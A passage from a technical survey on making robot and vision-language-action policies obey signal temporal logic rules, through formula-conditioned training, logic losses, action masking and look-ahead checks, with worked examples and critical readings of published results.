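Engineers can give such a policy the missing information by making the formula one of its inputs and training it on runs that satisfy the formula. Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor (2024), in *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning*, built PASTEL, an early example for a robot moving on a flat map. They started from PACT, a transformer that reads the states and actions so far and predicts the next ones. PASTEL also reads the text of an STL formula, such as $F_{[0,15]}(R_1 \wedge F_{[0,15]}R_2)$, which means "reach R1 and then R2". A text encoder turns the formula into a vector, which the model receives at every time step.

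A network may ignore an input, so PASTEL has two features to prevent this. In a cross-attention layer, the formula vector acts as a query that picks out related information from the states and actions. A relevance loss then compares the average formula vector $T$ with the average output $C$ of that layer:

$$L_{\text{spec}} = 1 - \cos(T, C).$$

The loss only compares vectors inside the network and never evaluates the formula on the trajectory, so a model with a perfect loss could still steer the robot into an obstacle.

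PASTEL was trained on 20,000 trajectories that an optimiser had computed for three formulas. In tests from 100 random starting states per formula, it satisfied the formulas in 26, 75 and 71 percent of runs, compared with 14, 41 and 46 percent for PACT. The abstract reports "74.3 %" higher satisfaction, which is the mean of the three relative gains. The average satisfaction rate rose from 34 to 57 percent. PACT's input also did not indicate which of the three formulas applied, so PASTEL's higher scores show little more than that it makes some use of the formula. Satisfaction dropped when the test formula named different regions, which suggests that PASTEL had partly memorised its three training formulas.

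### Asking for a robustness value

The model can also receive a rule as a number. *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2024) builds on the decision transformer, which learns from recorded runs. Each training sequence lists the states, the actions and the total reward still to come. At run time the user enters a high value for that total, and the model produces actions consistent with it.

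Guo and colleagues add two robustness values at every step. The prefix value covers the trajectory so far, and the suffix value covers the trajectory from the present step onward. In the earlier example of driving past the bedroom corner, the robot's distances from the bedroom at steps 0 to 3 were 0.50, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.30 m. At step 1, the rule "always outside the bedroom" therefore has a prefix value of 0.36 and a suffix value of 0.30. During training, software can compute both values because the trajectory is complete. At run time, it computes only the prefix value, and the user sets the suffix value to a small positive number to request a trajectory that follows the rule from then on.

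The tests used simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots. The table compares the method with a policy that imitates the training runs that followed the rule.

| Rule, as the paper describes it | Training runs that kept it | Imitation of those runs | Specification-conditioned transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay between two lines, and slow down within 5 steps of speeding | 20% | 78% | 97% |
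| Return within 5 steps of leaving the safe region | 8.5% | 49% | 86% |
| The same, and visit goal A before goal B | 3.5% | 34% | 76% |

So the model learned to follow rules that most of its training data broke. Standard methods that penalize violations mostly did much worse. They estimate the penalty for a state without its history, but whether the robot breaks a rule containing "within 5 steps" depends on how it reached that state.

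The 76 percent in the last row may refer to an easier rule than the one in the description. The printed formula expresses the order of the goals as $F(\neg B\;U\;A)$, and the outer $F$ makes this true as soon as the robot reaches A, even if it visited B first.

The transformer does not receive the formula as input. A suffix value of 0.1 means "satisfy the formula with a margin of 0.1" only for the formula used to compute the training values, so a new formula requires new values and retraining.

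### An automaton in the loss function

Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, put the rule into the training loss. They write it in a version of LTL for runs that end, and software translates it into an automaton. An ordinary automaton is no use for this purpose, because it jumps from state to state and training needs to know how a slight change in the network would alter the verdict. Their automaton therefore accepts blurred symbols. If a step puts a weight of 0.1 on "bomb" and 0.9 on "no bomb", the automaton moves to 0.1 "broken" and 0.9 "safe". After three such steps, $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ remains on "safe", and this is the estimated probability $P$ that the run satisfies "never step on a bomb". With $N$ sampled runs $\tau_i$, the losses are

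$$L_\varphi = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\tau_i \models \varphi)\Big), \qquad L = \alpha L_\varphi + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{data}},$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the recorded runs and $\alpha$ sets the balance. For the single run above, $L_\varphi$ is about 0.32.

In a small grid world, a decision transformer trained without the logic loss hit a bomb in every test. With the logic loss and the best value of $\alpha$, it always satisfied "never step on a bomb" and, after separate training, "reach a goal and never step on a bomb". When trained on the bomb rule alone, which doesn't require reaching a goal, it reached one only half of the time, and its average reward was slightly lower than without the logic loss.

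A trajectory transformer, which predicts states and rewards as well as actions, gained far less. Its satisfaction rate rose from 35 to 50 percent for the bomb rule and from 1.8 to 4.7 percent for the combined rule. Ansarifard and colleagues call the difference surprising but do not explain it. The perfect scores come from at most three training runs, with $\alpha$ chosen after the results were known, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably.

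### Logic-VLA: learning from matched flights

A logic loss also limits the network to the rule it was trained on. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a single policy that accepts a new STL formula at run time. They adapt π0.5, a VLA that generates actions by flow matching, to fly a simulated quadcopter in ten warehouses. The instruction specifies which regions to visit and in what order, and the formula adds conditions on the drone's position.

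The policy receives the formula as a graph. For example, the graph of

$$G_{[0,100]}(z \ge 1) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,200]}(x \ge 4)$$

has five nodes: "and" at the top, the two temporal operators below it, and one comparison under each of them. Every node carries numbers for its type, time window, coordinate and threshold. Information passes upwards from the comparisons, and the encoder averages all the nodes into one vector. The VLA receives this as extra tokens after those for the images and the instruction. The encoder's design comes from Meng and Fan's *TeLoGraF* (2025), a trajectory generator for STL formulas.

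Wang and colleagues first train the encoder on a simpler task, predicting the robustness of a given trajectory under a given formula. When training stopped after the next stage, a policy with this pretrained encoder satisfied 62 percent of the formulas it had trained on, compared with 47 percent for one whose encoder started from random weights.

The first stage of policy training is imitation. The researchers recorded 3,000 flights without any formula in mind, generated many formulas, and used software to check which flights satisfied which formulas. Filtering left 8,886 examples covering 1,224 formulas.

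Imitation shows the policy only flights that keep the rule. The second stage, called preference optimisation, uses 13,494 pairs of flights with the same instruction, the same warehouse and similar starting positions, where one flight clearly satisfies the formula and the other clearly violates it. Let $\ell$ be the model's flow-matching loss on a flight, averaged over several action chunks. A low loss means that the model would be likely to fly this way. The averaging is necessary because a formula judges the whole flight and a single chunk may be neither right nor wrong. Training compares the current model with a frozen copy from the first stage:

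$$q = \ell_{\text{frozen}} - \ell_{\text{current}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta\,(q^{+} - q^{-}),$$

where $+$ marks the satisfying flight, $-$ marks the violating one, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. It pushes $\Delta$ towards a fixed positive target.

On its own, this objective can improve even when the model gets worse at the satisfying flight. Suppose the frozen copy has a loss of 1.0 on both flights, while the current model has 1.2 on the satisfying flight and 1.8 on the violating one. Then $q^{+} = -0.2$, $q^{-} = -0.8$ and $\Delta = 0.6\beta$, which counts as an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty, called an anchor, for any increase in the loss on the satisfying flight, which is 0.2 in this case.

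They tested the policy on formulas from training, on formulas with the same structures but new thresholds and time windows, and on formulas with new structures. Each table cell lists the results in that order. Robustness is in the units of the drone's coordinates, presumably metres.

| Policy | Satisfaction rate (%) | Task success rate (%) | Lowest robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 41.3 / 50.0 / 56.8 | 90.5 / 93.9 / 89.3 | −9.11 / −5.80 / −6.98 |
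| Imitation only | 61.7 / 59.5 / 64.5 | 87.2 / 91.2 / 85.2 | −5.09 / −5.05 / −4.64 |
| Imitation, maximising robustness | 76.2 / 71.1 / 77.5 | 68.5 / 75.9 / 68.6 | −5.72 / −4.94 / −4.92 |
| The same, with double weight on robustness | 78.8 / 72.1 / 81.8 | 45.0 / 47.4 / 42.0 | −5.79 / −7.31 / −3.82 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 74.8 / 82.0 | 89.0 / 92.2 / 87.5 | −1.62 / −3.79 / −2.46 |

Logic-VLA has the highest satisfaction rate in all three settings, though only narrowly in the third, and loses less than two points of task success. The 82.0 percent on new structures is less impressive than it looks, because these formulas come from only three templates and a policy that ignored them already satisfied 56.8 percent. Logic-VLA's satisfaction rate was 41 points higher than that policy's on formulas from training and about 25 points higher on each kind of new formula. The paper reports satisfaction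 and task success separately, but the two rates imply that between 71 and 82 percent of flights with formulas from training achieved both.

Maximising robustness directly seriously harmed task performance. Once a flight satisfies the formula, extra clearance does not help the user, yet the objective keeps rewarding it. With double weight on robustness, mean robustness on formulas from training reached 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA, but the drone completed fewer than half of its tasks. The preference objective stops rewarding robustness at its target, so it is less likely to push the drone away from its route.

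The graph helped less than the training did, at least on new formulas. When Wang and colleagues kept both training stages but put the formula into the instruction as text, the policy satisfied 70.1 percent of formulas with new thresholds and time windows, compared with 74.8 percent with the graph. The difference was larger on formulas from training, where the policy satisfied 66.5 percent with text and 82.0 percent with the graph.

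These results all come from a simulator that moves the drone to the positions the policy outputs, which presumably leaves out most of the tracking errors of a real flight. They may also depend on the benchmark. *GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted Logic-VLA to a simulated car, where it satisfied the formula in 1.6 percent of single attempts, compared with 17.2 percent for the paper's own model. A competing group made the adaptation and the task was different, but the result suggests that the 82 percent may not hold on another robot.

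### Finding the objects that a formula names

Logic-VLA's formulas refer to coordinates, so the policy can interpret "$x \ge 4$" without recognising anything. A rule such as "stay away from object 3" is harder. *Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula graph that identifies objects by number and contains no positions, so the network has to find the objects in the images. Cross-attention links each predicate to parts of the images, and an extra training loss rewards attention to the right place. A flow-matching module then generates a whole trajectory at once.

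A task counts as solved under the main measure if at least one of many generated trajectories satisfies the formula. The table compares this with the result for a single trajectory. It also compares the image-based model with one that receives exact object positions.

| Simulated robot | Input | One trajectory | Best of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda arm | Images | 3.4% | 67.5% (of 1,024) |
| Panda arm | Exact positions | 4.7% | 59.1% (of 1,024) |
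| Ant robot in a maze | Images | 43.8% | 96.4% (of 256) |
| Ant robot in a maze | Exact positions | 61.5% | 96.9% (of 256) |

A robot can execute only one trajectory, so the large numbers apply only if something picks out a good one. The researchers made that selection using the true object positions, which the model is meant to do without. They acknowledge that the measure describes coverage, not the performance of a deployed system.

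Generating more trajectories would not solve every task either. About a third of the arm tasks had no successful trajectory among 1,024. If each trajectory had an independent 3.4 percent chance of success, virtually every task would have had at least one, so the chance on the failed tasks must be far below that average.

Replanning from new images raised the best-of-1,024 rate of *GraF-VTA*, the successor model, from 22.7 to 64.1 percent on the simulated car. In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) present another successor, a VLA that receives only the formula and no natural-language instruction. It satisfied 18.8 percent of new formulas on the Panda arm with one trajectory each. They also found that a formula can be a worse input than a sentence. Without special pretraining, their model completed five household-style tasks in a row in 30.8 percent of tests,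 compared with 48.6 percent for a similar model with ordinary instructions. After pretraining on robot data with formulas, the figure was 62.3 percent.

In all of these vision models, the formula stays the same throughout the run, and the network must infer from the images which parts are already done. This can be impossible, since a robot that has visited R1 and left may see the same view as one that has never been there. *GraF-VTA* keeps a short history of images, which helps but covers only the recent past. *Exploiting Transformer in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Temporal Logic Motion Planning* (Zhang, Wang and Kan, 2023) uses software to rewrite an LTL formula after every step, so that "R1 and then R2" becomes "R2" once the robot has reached R1. The transformer then reads only what remains, but the software needs a reliable signal that the robot has reached R1.

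### Why training gives no hard guarantee

None of these methods can guarantee that the next run will satisfy the formula. In a policy that chooses from a list of actions, training can make a forbidden action unlikely, but the softmax function never gives it a probability of exactly zero. Idealised flow matching also leaves every action chunk possible, including one that crosses a forbidden boundary, because it applies a smooth, reversible map to Gaussian noise, which can take any value.

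Instead of sampling an action, a policy can always take the highest-scoring one, as Ansarifard and colleagues' models do in their tests. Whether it obeys the rule then depends on the network ranking actions correctly in states it has never seen, and nobody has proved that it does. Guo and colleagues write that "strict zero-constraint violation is difficult if not impossible in a model-free setting".

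A good average robustness does not limit how badly a single flight can violate the formula. On formulas with new thresholds and time windows, Logic-VLA had a mean robustness of +0.89, but about a quarter of its 990 flights violated the formula, the worst by 3.79. An untested starting position could produce a larger violation. The policy also flies 40 actions between camera updates, and no part of the system checks those actions against the formula.

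Training is still worth doing. Logic-VLA needs neither a motion model nor a separate measurement of the drone's coordinates at run time, because it uses the true positions only to label the training flights. Its loss of task success is also small compared with the 10 to 22.5 points that the SPOC policy lost under Yüksel and Aksaray's run-time method, although that method was tested on different tasks and provides a proof. Meng and Fan write that a robot using *TeLoGraF* would need a safety filter or a backup policy before deployment. Training makes filtering easier, because a mask has fewer likely actions to remove when the policy already usually keeps the rule.

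## Masking unsafe actions as the policy chooses them

A program can mask an unsafe action only if it can predict where that action would take the robot, because a robot policy outputs actions while the rules concern positions. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, a blog post about SafeDec, explains that the check therefore has to simulate what each action would do. Keeping a language model's output valid JSON, a common data format, requires no simulation, because a program can rule out a bad next token by reading the text so far.

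SafeDec, which Kapoor and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, runs this check between the policy's last layer and the random draw. It needs the logits, the robot's position and a motion model. The network's weights stay as they are, so a user can change the rule from one run to the next. At each time step, the software does the following:

1. It reads the logit $z_i$ of every action $a_i$ the robot could take.
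2. It predicts the state that each action would lead to, $\hat{x}_i = f(x_t, a_i)$.
3. It adds $\hat{x}_i$ to the trajectory so far and evaluates the STL formula $\varphi$ on the result.
4. It changes the logits accordingly, applies the softmax function and draws an action.

The motion model $f$ treats the robot as a unicycle, which rolls along its heading and turns. If the robot is at $(x, y)$ with heading $\theta$, an action that drives a distance $d$ and then turns by $\omega$ gives

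$$x' = x + d\cos\theta, \qquad y' = y + d\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \omega.$$

The predicted position is enough to check "never enter region R", and the formulas in *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025, since retitled) test only that position. Rules that depend on earlier positions must be checked against the whole trajectory. For example, "once you have left the kitchen, do not return" allows a step through the kitchen door on the first visit but forbids the same step on the second.

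SafeDec has a hard and a soft version. The hard version is masking in the strict sense:

$$\tilde{z}_i = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the extended trajectory violates } \varphi,\\ z_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the softmax function gives a violating action a probability of exactly zero. The soft version keeps every action and adds a bonus that grows with the robustness $\rho_i$ of the extended trajectory:

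$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i + \beta\,e^{\alpha\rho_i}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how steeply the bonus rises with robustness, and $\beta$ sets its size. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), a paper on generating structured text, points out that reweighting only changes how likely the options are. The soft version therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will choose a safe action.

### Four moves near a forbidden region

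Suppose a robot stands 0.1 m from the straight edge of a forbidden region and can take one of four steps, each 0.2 m long. The policy prefers step A, which goes straight at the region and would end 0.1 m inside it. Step B slants towards the region, C slants away from it, and D goes straight back.

The table also includes the usual alternative to masking, a filter modelled on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a capable but unproven controller runs the system until a monitor predicts a safety problem, and then a simple, provably safe controller takes over. Kapoor and colleagues' version samples an action from the policy and, if the action would break the rule, replaces it with a default that cannot break it immediately, such as turning on the spot. In this example the default is D. The soft version uses $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

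| Step | Logit | Robustness | Policy alone | Filter | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.10 | 58% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 21% | 21% | 51% | 17% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.20 | 13% | 13% | 31% | 21% |
| D | 0 | 0.30 | 8% | 66% | 19% | 30% |

The filter and the hard version both rule out A. The filter moves A's 58 percent to D, the step with the lowest probability under the policy, while the hard version divides it among the other steps in proportion to their probabilities, so B stays ahead of C and C ahead of D. Drawing again until an allowed action comes up would give the same probabilities as the hard version. The benefit over the Simplex-style filter therefore comes from using the policy's probabilities for the remaining steps, and whether the software intervenes before or after the draw matters little.

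In the soft version, the forbidden step, A, is still the most likely. Its logit rises from 2 to 2.30, because even a violating action gets a small bonus, and D's rises from 0 to 2.24. With $\beta = 2$, the probability of A drops to 0.3 percent, but D then gets 95 percent, so the robot backs away almost regardless of the policy's original logits. No finite $\beta$ brings the probability of A to zero.

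The bonus also grows steeply with distance from the region. At the original settings, it is 27 for a position 0.8 m away and 74 for one 1 m away. A difference of 47 between two logits makes the action leading to the farther position practically certain, so a robot that scored each predicted position separately would move away from a region that poses no threat. Scoring the whole trajectory prevents this, because "always" takes the minimum over time and no later step can raise the score above the smallest clearance so far. But once the robot has passed 5 cm from the region, all later positions with more than 5 cm of clearance score the same. Anyone who implements the formula would probably want to cap the robustness at a comfortable clearance.

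Kapoor and colleagues argue that the soft version has an advantage when the motion model is slightly wrong, because the policy can still choose a safe action that the model wrongly predicts is unsafe. However, the policy can also still choose actions that really are unsafe.

### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions in simulated houses with three transformer policies. SPOC learned by imitation, PoliFormer by reinforcement learning, and FLaRe by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The four rules required the robot to avoid random regions, stay inside permitted regions, visit regions in order, and not return to a region after leaving it. They ran 200 episodes in each setting.

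Each pair of numbers in the table gives the satisfaction rate and the task success rate, in percent. The filter and the hard version satisfied the formula in every episode, so their columns show only task success.

| Rule | Policy | No enforcement | Filter | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Avoid | FLaRe | 75.5 / 82.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
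| Avoid | PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Geofence | SPOC | 78.0 / 81.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 95.5 / 80.0 |
| Geofence | FLaRe | 68.0 / 81.0 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 80.0 / 71.5 |
| Geofence | PoliFormer | 73.0 / 81.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |
| Order | SPOC | 76.0 / 80.0 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 91.0 / 75.0 |
| Order | FLaRe | 72.0 / 80.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 89.0 / 79.5 |
| Order | PoliFormer | 71.0 / 81.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 95.0 / 78.0 |
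| No return | SPOC | 84.0 / 79.5 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 96.0 / 77.5 |
| No return | FLaRe | 82.0 / 81.0 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 96.0 / 80.0 |
| No return | PoliFormer | 82.0 / 79.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 94.0 / 74.0 |

The perfect satisfaction rates depend on the simulated robot moving much as the unicycle model predicts, and they fell slightly when the researchers added small random errors to the motion. The check takes only about ten microseconds per time step.

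Hard masking beats the filter in all twelve settings, by 0.5 to 5 points. The paper's text and Kapoor and colleagues' conference poster both report a gain of 0.5 to 3 points, but PoliFormer gains 5 points under both the ordering rule and the geofence. With 200 episodes per setting, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 points in either direction, so the result from any single setting is weak evidence. Twelve gaps in the same direction, averaging 2.8 points, are less likely to be due to chance.

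Hard masking lowers task success by 1 to 13.5 points compared with no enforcement, or 7.6 on average. This comparison understates the benefit of masking, because the success rate without enforcement also counts episodes in which the robot reached the sofa by driving through a forbidden region. For a user who needs both results, the relevant measure is the share of episodes that satisfied the rule and completed the task. Under hard masking, that share equals the task success rate. Without enforcement, it cannot exceed the satisfaction rate. For SPOC with the "avoid" rule, the share is 72.5 percent with hard masking and at most 72.0 percent without. Hard masking also does better for the other two policies under this rule, however much the successful episodes and the rule-satisfying episodes overlap without enforcement.

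The same reasoning casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the soft version offers the better trade-off. The soft version loses only 3.1 points of task success on average, but it breaks the rule in 4 to 20 percent of episodes. If rule satisfaction and task success were independent, the hard version would achieve both in more episodes in eight of the twelve settings, though sometimes only slightly more. For FLaRe with the "avoid" rule, it would achieve both in 81 percent of episodes, compared with 68 percent for the soft version. The soft version makes sense for preferences, such as staying off the carpet, where an occasional violation does little harm.

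It also needs tuning for each policy. With PoliFormer, raising $\beta$ improved both satisfaction and task success until $\beta = 10$, after which success declined. With FLaRe, raising $\beta$ always increased satisfaction but reduced success.

Some loss of task success is unavoidable under any strict method, since a random region can block the only route to the target. Masking can cause further failures when the policy puts most of its probability on the forbidden action. Suppose the policy gives "forward" 96 percent, "turn left" 2 percent, and "turn right" and "end the task" 1 percent each. Masking "forward" and rescaling the rest raises "end the task" from 1 percent to 25, even though the original small probabilities may be little more than noise from training.

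### Why masking each step differs from conditioning the whole run

Kapoor and colleagues define an ideal target for their method. Let the policy run freely many times, discard every run that breaks the rule, and keep the others in the proportions in which they occurred. With $\pi$ as the policy's distribution over whole action sequences, the target is

$$Q(a_{0:T}) = \frac{\pi(a_{0:T})\;\mathbf{1}[\text{run satisfies }\varphi]}{\sum_{a'_{0:T}} \pi(a'_{0:T})\;\mathbf{1}[\text{run satisfies }\varphi]},$$

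where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A robot that followed $Q$ would always satisfy the rule and would otherwise behave as the policy does when it happens to satisfy the rule by itself.

Masking one step at a time does not sample from this target. For example, the robot looking for an alarm clock must stay out of the bedroom. At a junction, the policy chooses the corridor with probability 0.6 and the hall with probability 0.4. The corridor leads past the bedroom, which the policy then enters with probability 0.9. The hall leads to another clock in the bathroom and involves no forbidden step.

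| Run | Policy alone | Conditioned on the rule | Masked at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, then into the bedroom | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Corridor, then past the door | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| Hall | 40% | 87% | 40% |

At the junction, neither choice breaks the rule, so the mask changes nothing and the robot heads for the corridor 60 percent of the time. The mask intervenes only at the bedroom door, where it forces the robot to continue in a way the policy would rarely have chosen. Without the mask, only 13 percent of the runs that keep the rule use the corridor. The masked robot is as safe as in those runs, but it often ends up outside a room it may not enter, while the clock it could use is elsewhere.

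Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the exact stepwise rule for language models. In the notation used here, with $h$ as the history so far, it is

$$Q(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid h)\;c(h, a),$$

where $c(h,a)$ is the probability that the unconstrained policy would go on to satisfy the rule after taking action $a$. For the corridor $c = 0.1$ and for the hall $c = 1$, so the weights at the junction are $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ and $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, which gives 13 and 87 percent. Masking replaces $c$ with 1 for every action it allows and 0 for the rest.

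The effect can be large. Park and colleagues asked the language model Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time. They then used masking to impose a grammar that accepted 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. Only 30 percent of the outputs now ended in 1, because the model often began with 0, which the grammar allowed, and masking then forced it to complete the string as 00000.

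Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that masking matches exact conditioning at a given step only if $c$ is the same for all allowed options. They also bound the error in terms of the ratio $\Gamma$ between the largest and smallest value of $c$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{masked}\,\|\,\text{conditioned}) \le \log \Gamma.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At the junction, $\Gamma = 10$ and the bound is 2.3, while the actual divergence is 0.6. The bound is useful mainly when $\Gamma$ is close to 1, as in an open room where every allowed move leaves many ways to stay safe. If an allowed action leads to a dead end, $c$ is zero for that action and the bound becomes infinite.

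At any single step, masking is the smallest change to the policy that rules out forbidden actions. Of all distributions that give those actions zero probability, the rescaled one diverges least from the policy's own. Yüksel and Aksaray state the same principle as an optimisation problem: change the policy's action probabilities as little as possible while satisfying the formula. However, minimising the change at each step does not minimise the change over the whole run.

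This is hard to reconcile with SafeDec's stated aim of enforcing rules "without distorting the model's distribution". Kapoor and colleagues cite Park and colleagues when they criticise filtering for such distortion, but Park and colleagues demonstrated the distortion in masking. Discarding whole runs that break the rule avoids the distortion, but a robot that has already driven into the bedroom cannot discard that run.

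### Correcting the bias, and why robots make it harder

Language-model researchers have developed several corrections. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* starts with masking and records how much probability each mask removed, which it uses to improve its estimates of $c$ as the model produces more samples. The estimates eventually converge to the true values, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), they can take thousands of samples to start converging.

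*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses importance sampling, which generates several complete candidates and weights them to undo the bias. If masking produces the candidates, each one's weight is the product of the probabilities left after masking at each step. In the alarm-clock example, a corridor run has a weight of $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$, because the mask at the bedroom door left only a tenth of the probability. A hall run has a weight of 1. Out of 100 masked runs, 60 would use the corridor and 40 the hall, and the weighted totals of 6 and 40 again give 13 and 87 percent. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) aims to generate better candidates, since a plain mask is a yes-or-no signal that doesn't indicate how likely a valid continuation is.

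This kind of look-ahead already works for plans written in words. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) removes every token that cannot lead to a valid completion and favours those that lead to completions to which the language model assigns high probability. With it, Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, beat every model on the leaderboard of a household planning benchmark, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Those two models are old now, but the comparison still shows how much a small planner can gain.

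A policy that works from camera images is harder to correct than a language model. A language model's next input is its own output, so the software can estimate $c$ by letting it continue generating text. To estimate $c$ for the corridor, the software would have to predict what the policy will do at the bedroom door, which depends on an image the camera has not yet taken. This would require a simulator or a learned model that predicts images, and errors in those predictions would affect the estimate. If the software still masks every violating action, a bad estimate does not weaken the guarantee and only makes the robot choose poorly among the allowed actions.

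The same problem can arise within a single movement of a robot arm, because an autoregressive VLA may pick the shifts in $x$, $y$ and $z$ one token at a time. If the rule keeps the gripper out of a box, whether a movement breaks it depends on all three shifts together. The software can mask values of $z$ once $x$ and $y$ are chosen, but it can rule out a value of $x$ only if every choice of $y$ and $z would end in the box. The policy may therefore choose an $x$ that made sense only for a grasp inside the box, and then have to end the movement somewhere else. Sampling complete movements and rejecting the forbidden ones preserves the relative probabilities the policy gives the allowed movements at that step, but it may take many samples when most of the likely movements are forbidden.

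### Why safety costs remain under a hard mask

Kapoor and colleagues also combined SafeDec with a policy that had already learned to be careful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, fine-tuned SPOC with a method they call the integrated safety approach (ISA). Their simulator charges a cost of 1 for each unsafe event, such as colliding in a tight corner or touching a hot stove. Training maximises the expected reward $J_r$ while keeping the expected cost $J_c$ below a limit $b$. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the cost counts, and after each round of training it changes by

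$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - b),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. As long as the robot exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more.

Training allowed ISA up to 20 percent of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 unsafe events per run. ISA met this limit in navigation tests, with a cost of 1.85 compared with 12.36 for FLaRe, and completed slightly more tasks. *ShieldVLA* (2026) notes that penalties on expected cost often do not eliminate violations. Its method trains the policy to recognise when the robot is close to an unsafe state and then put recovery ahead of reward, which reduced the cost by a further 57 percent on average compared with *SafeVLA*.

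For the comparison, Kapoor and colleagues wrote STL rules about fragile and dangerous objects and counted only the costs for those two categories.

| Method | Safety cost per run | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ISA | 0.205 | 86.5% |
| ISA with hard masking | 0.015 | 82.0% |
| ISA with the soft version | 0.060 | 86.0% |
| FLaRe | 0.192 | 82.0% |
| FLaRe with hard masking | 0.115 | 84.0% |
| FLaRe with the soft version | 0.155 | 79.0% |

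Over 200 runs, hard masking cut ISA's unsafe events from 41 to three. FLaRe's cost fell by only 40 percent. If the mask removes every action that violates the formula, it is odd that any cost remains, yet 60 percent does.

The most likely explanation is that the formula and the cost measure different things. SafeDec's predicates describe where the robot is, while *SafeVLA* counts an event when the robot is touching a listed object and that object's state changes. A robot whose centre stays outside the forbidden zone can still knock over a vase with its arm, push a chair into the vase, or bump into a shelf and get stuck somewhere the unicycle model did not predict. The formula may hold in all these cases, at least on the predicted path, while the cost goes up.

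The difference between the two policies fits this explanation. With hard masking, FLaRe still has almost eight times ISA's cost, so the mask cannot be blocking every way of doing damage. In *SafeVLA*'s breakdown, FLaRe also has about seven times ISA's cost from collisions in corners and with objects outside the camera's view. A clumsier robot presumably breaks things in more ways that a rule about positions does not cover.

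The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report a combined cost for the two object categories of 0.09 for ISA and 0.27 for FLaRe, whereas Kapoor and colleagues measured almost equal costs before masking. The events that add to the cost are rare and can come in bursts. If a robot pushes against the same stove for 20 steps and each step counts, that run adds 0.1 to the average over 200 runs.

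The two categories also make up only 5 percent of ISA's total cost in *SafeVLA*, while corners and objects outside the camera's view account for 92 percent. To prevent those collisions, a mask would need a map of the obstacles, including the ones the camera can no longer see, and a motion model of the robot's whole body.

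## Enforcing deadlines and visiting orders by looking ahead

Even with a perfect map and a perfect motion model, a mask that checks only the next state can allow an action when the robot is already certain to break the rule. Suppose a robot drives at its top speed of 1 m/s towards a forbidden zone that it cannot steer around, and can brake at 1 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.5\ \text{m},$$

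so at 0.45 m from the zone it is too late. But if the software chooses an action every 0.1 s, the next state is at least 0.35 m outside the zone, and a one-step check allows every action, including full speed ahead. Even if the robot brakes as hard as it can from that moment, the check approves six steps in a row and finds on the seventh that every action ends inside the zone.

A one-step check fails on deadlines in the same way, because long before the deadline passes, the household robot can already be too far from its charger to reach it in time. The check can only treat "not docked yet" as a violation, which masks every action from the start, or as undecided, which masks nothing until the last step.

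### Dead ends and recursive feasibility

Han, Li and Yin (2025), in *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic*, define violation to cover both cases. The first part of a run counts as a violation if no sequence of control inputs can complete it into a trajectory that satisfies the formula. In one of their examples, a robot moves at most one unit per second along each axis. Within 6 seconds it must visit a square $A_1$, which spans 3 to 5 on both axes, and begin a two-second stay in $A_2$, which spans 6 to 8. From (12, 12) the robot needs seven seconds to reach $A_1$, so the formula is violated before it moves. From (11, 11) it can just succeed by driving diagonally at full speed, crossing $A_2$ between seconds 3 and 5 and entering $A_1$ at second 6.

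To avoid dead ends, a check has to be recursively feasible, which means that each permitted action leaves at least one permitted continuation. Let $V$ be the set of states that the check accepts, and let it permit the actions that lead back into this set:

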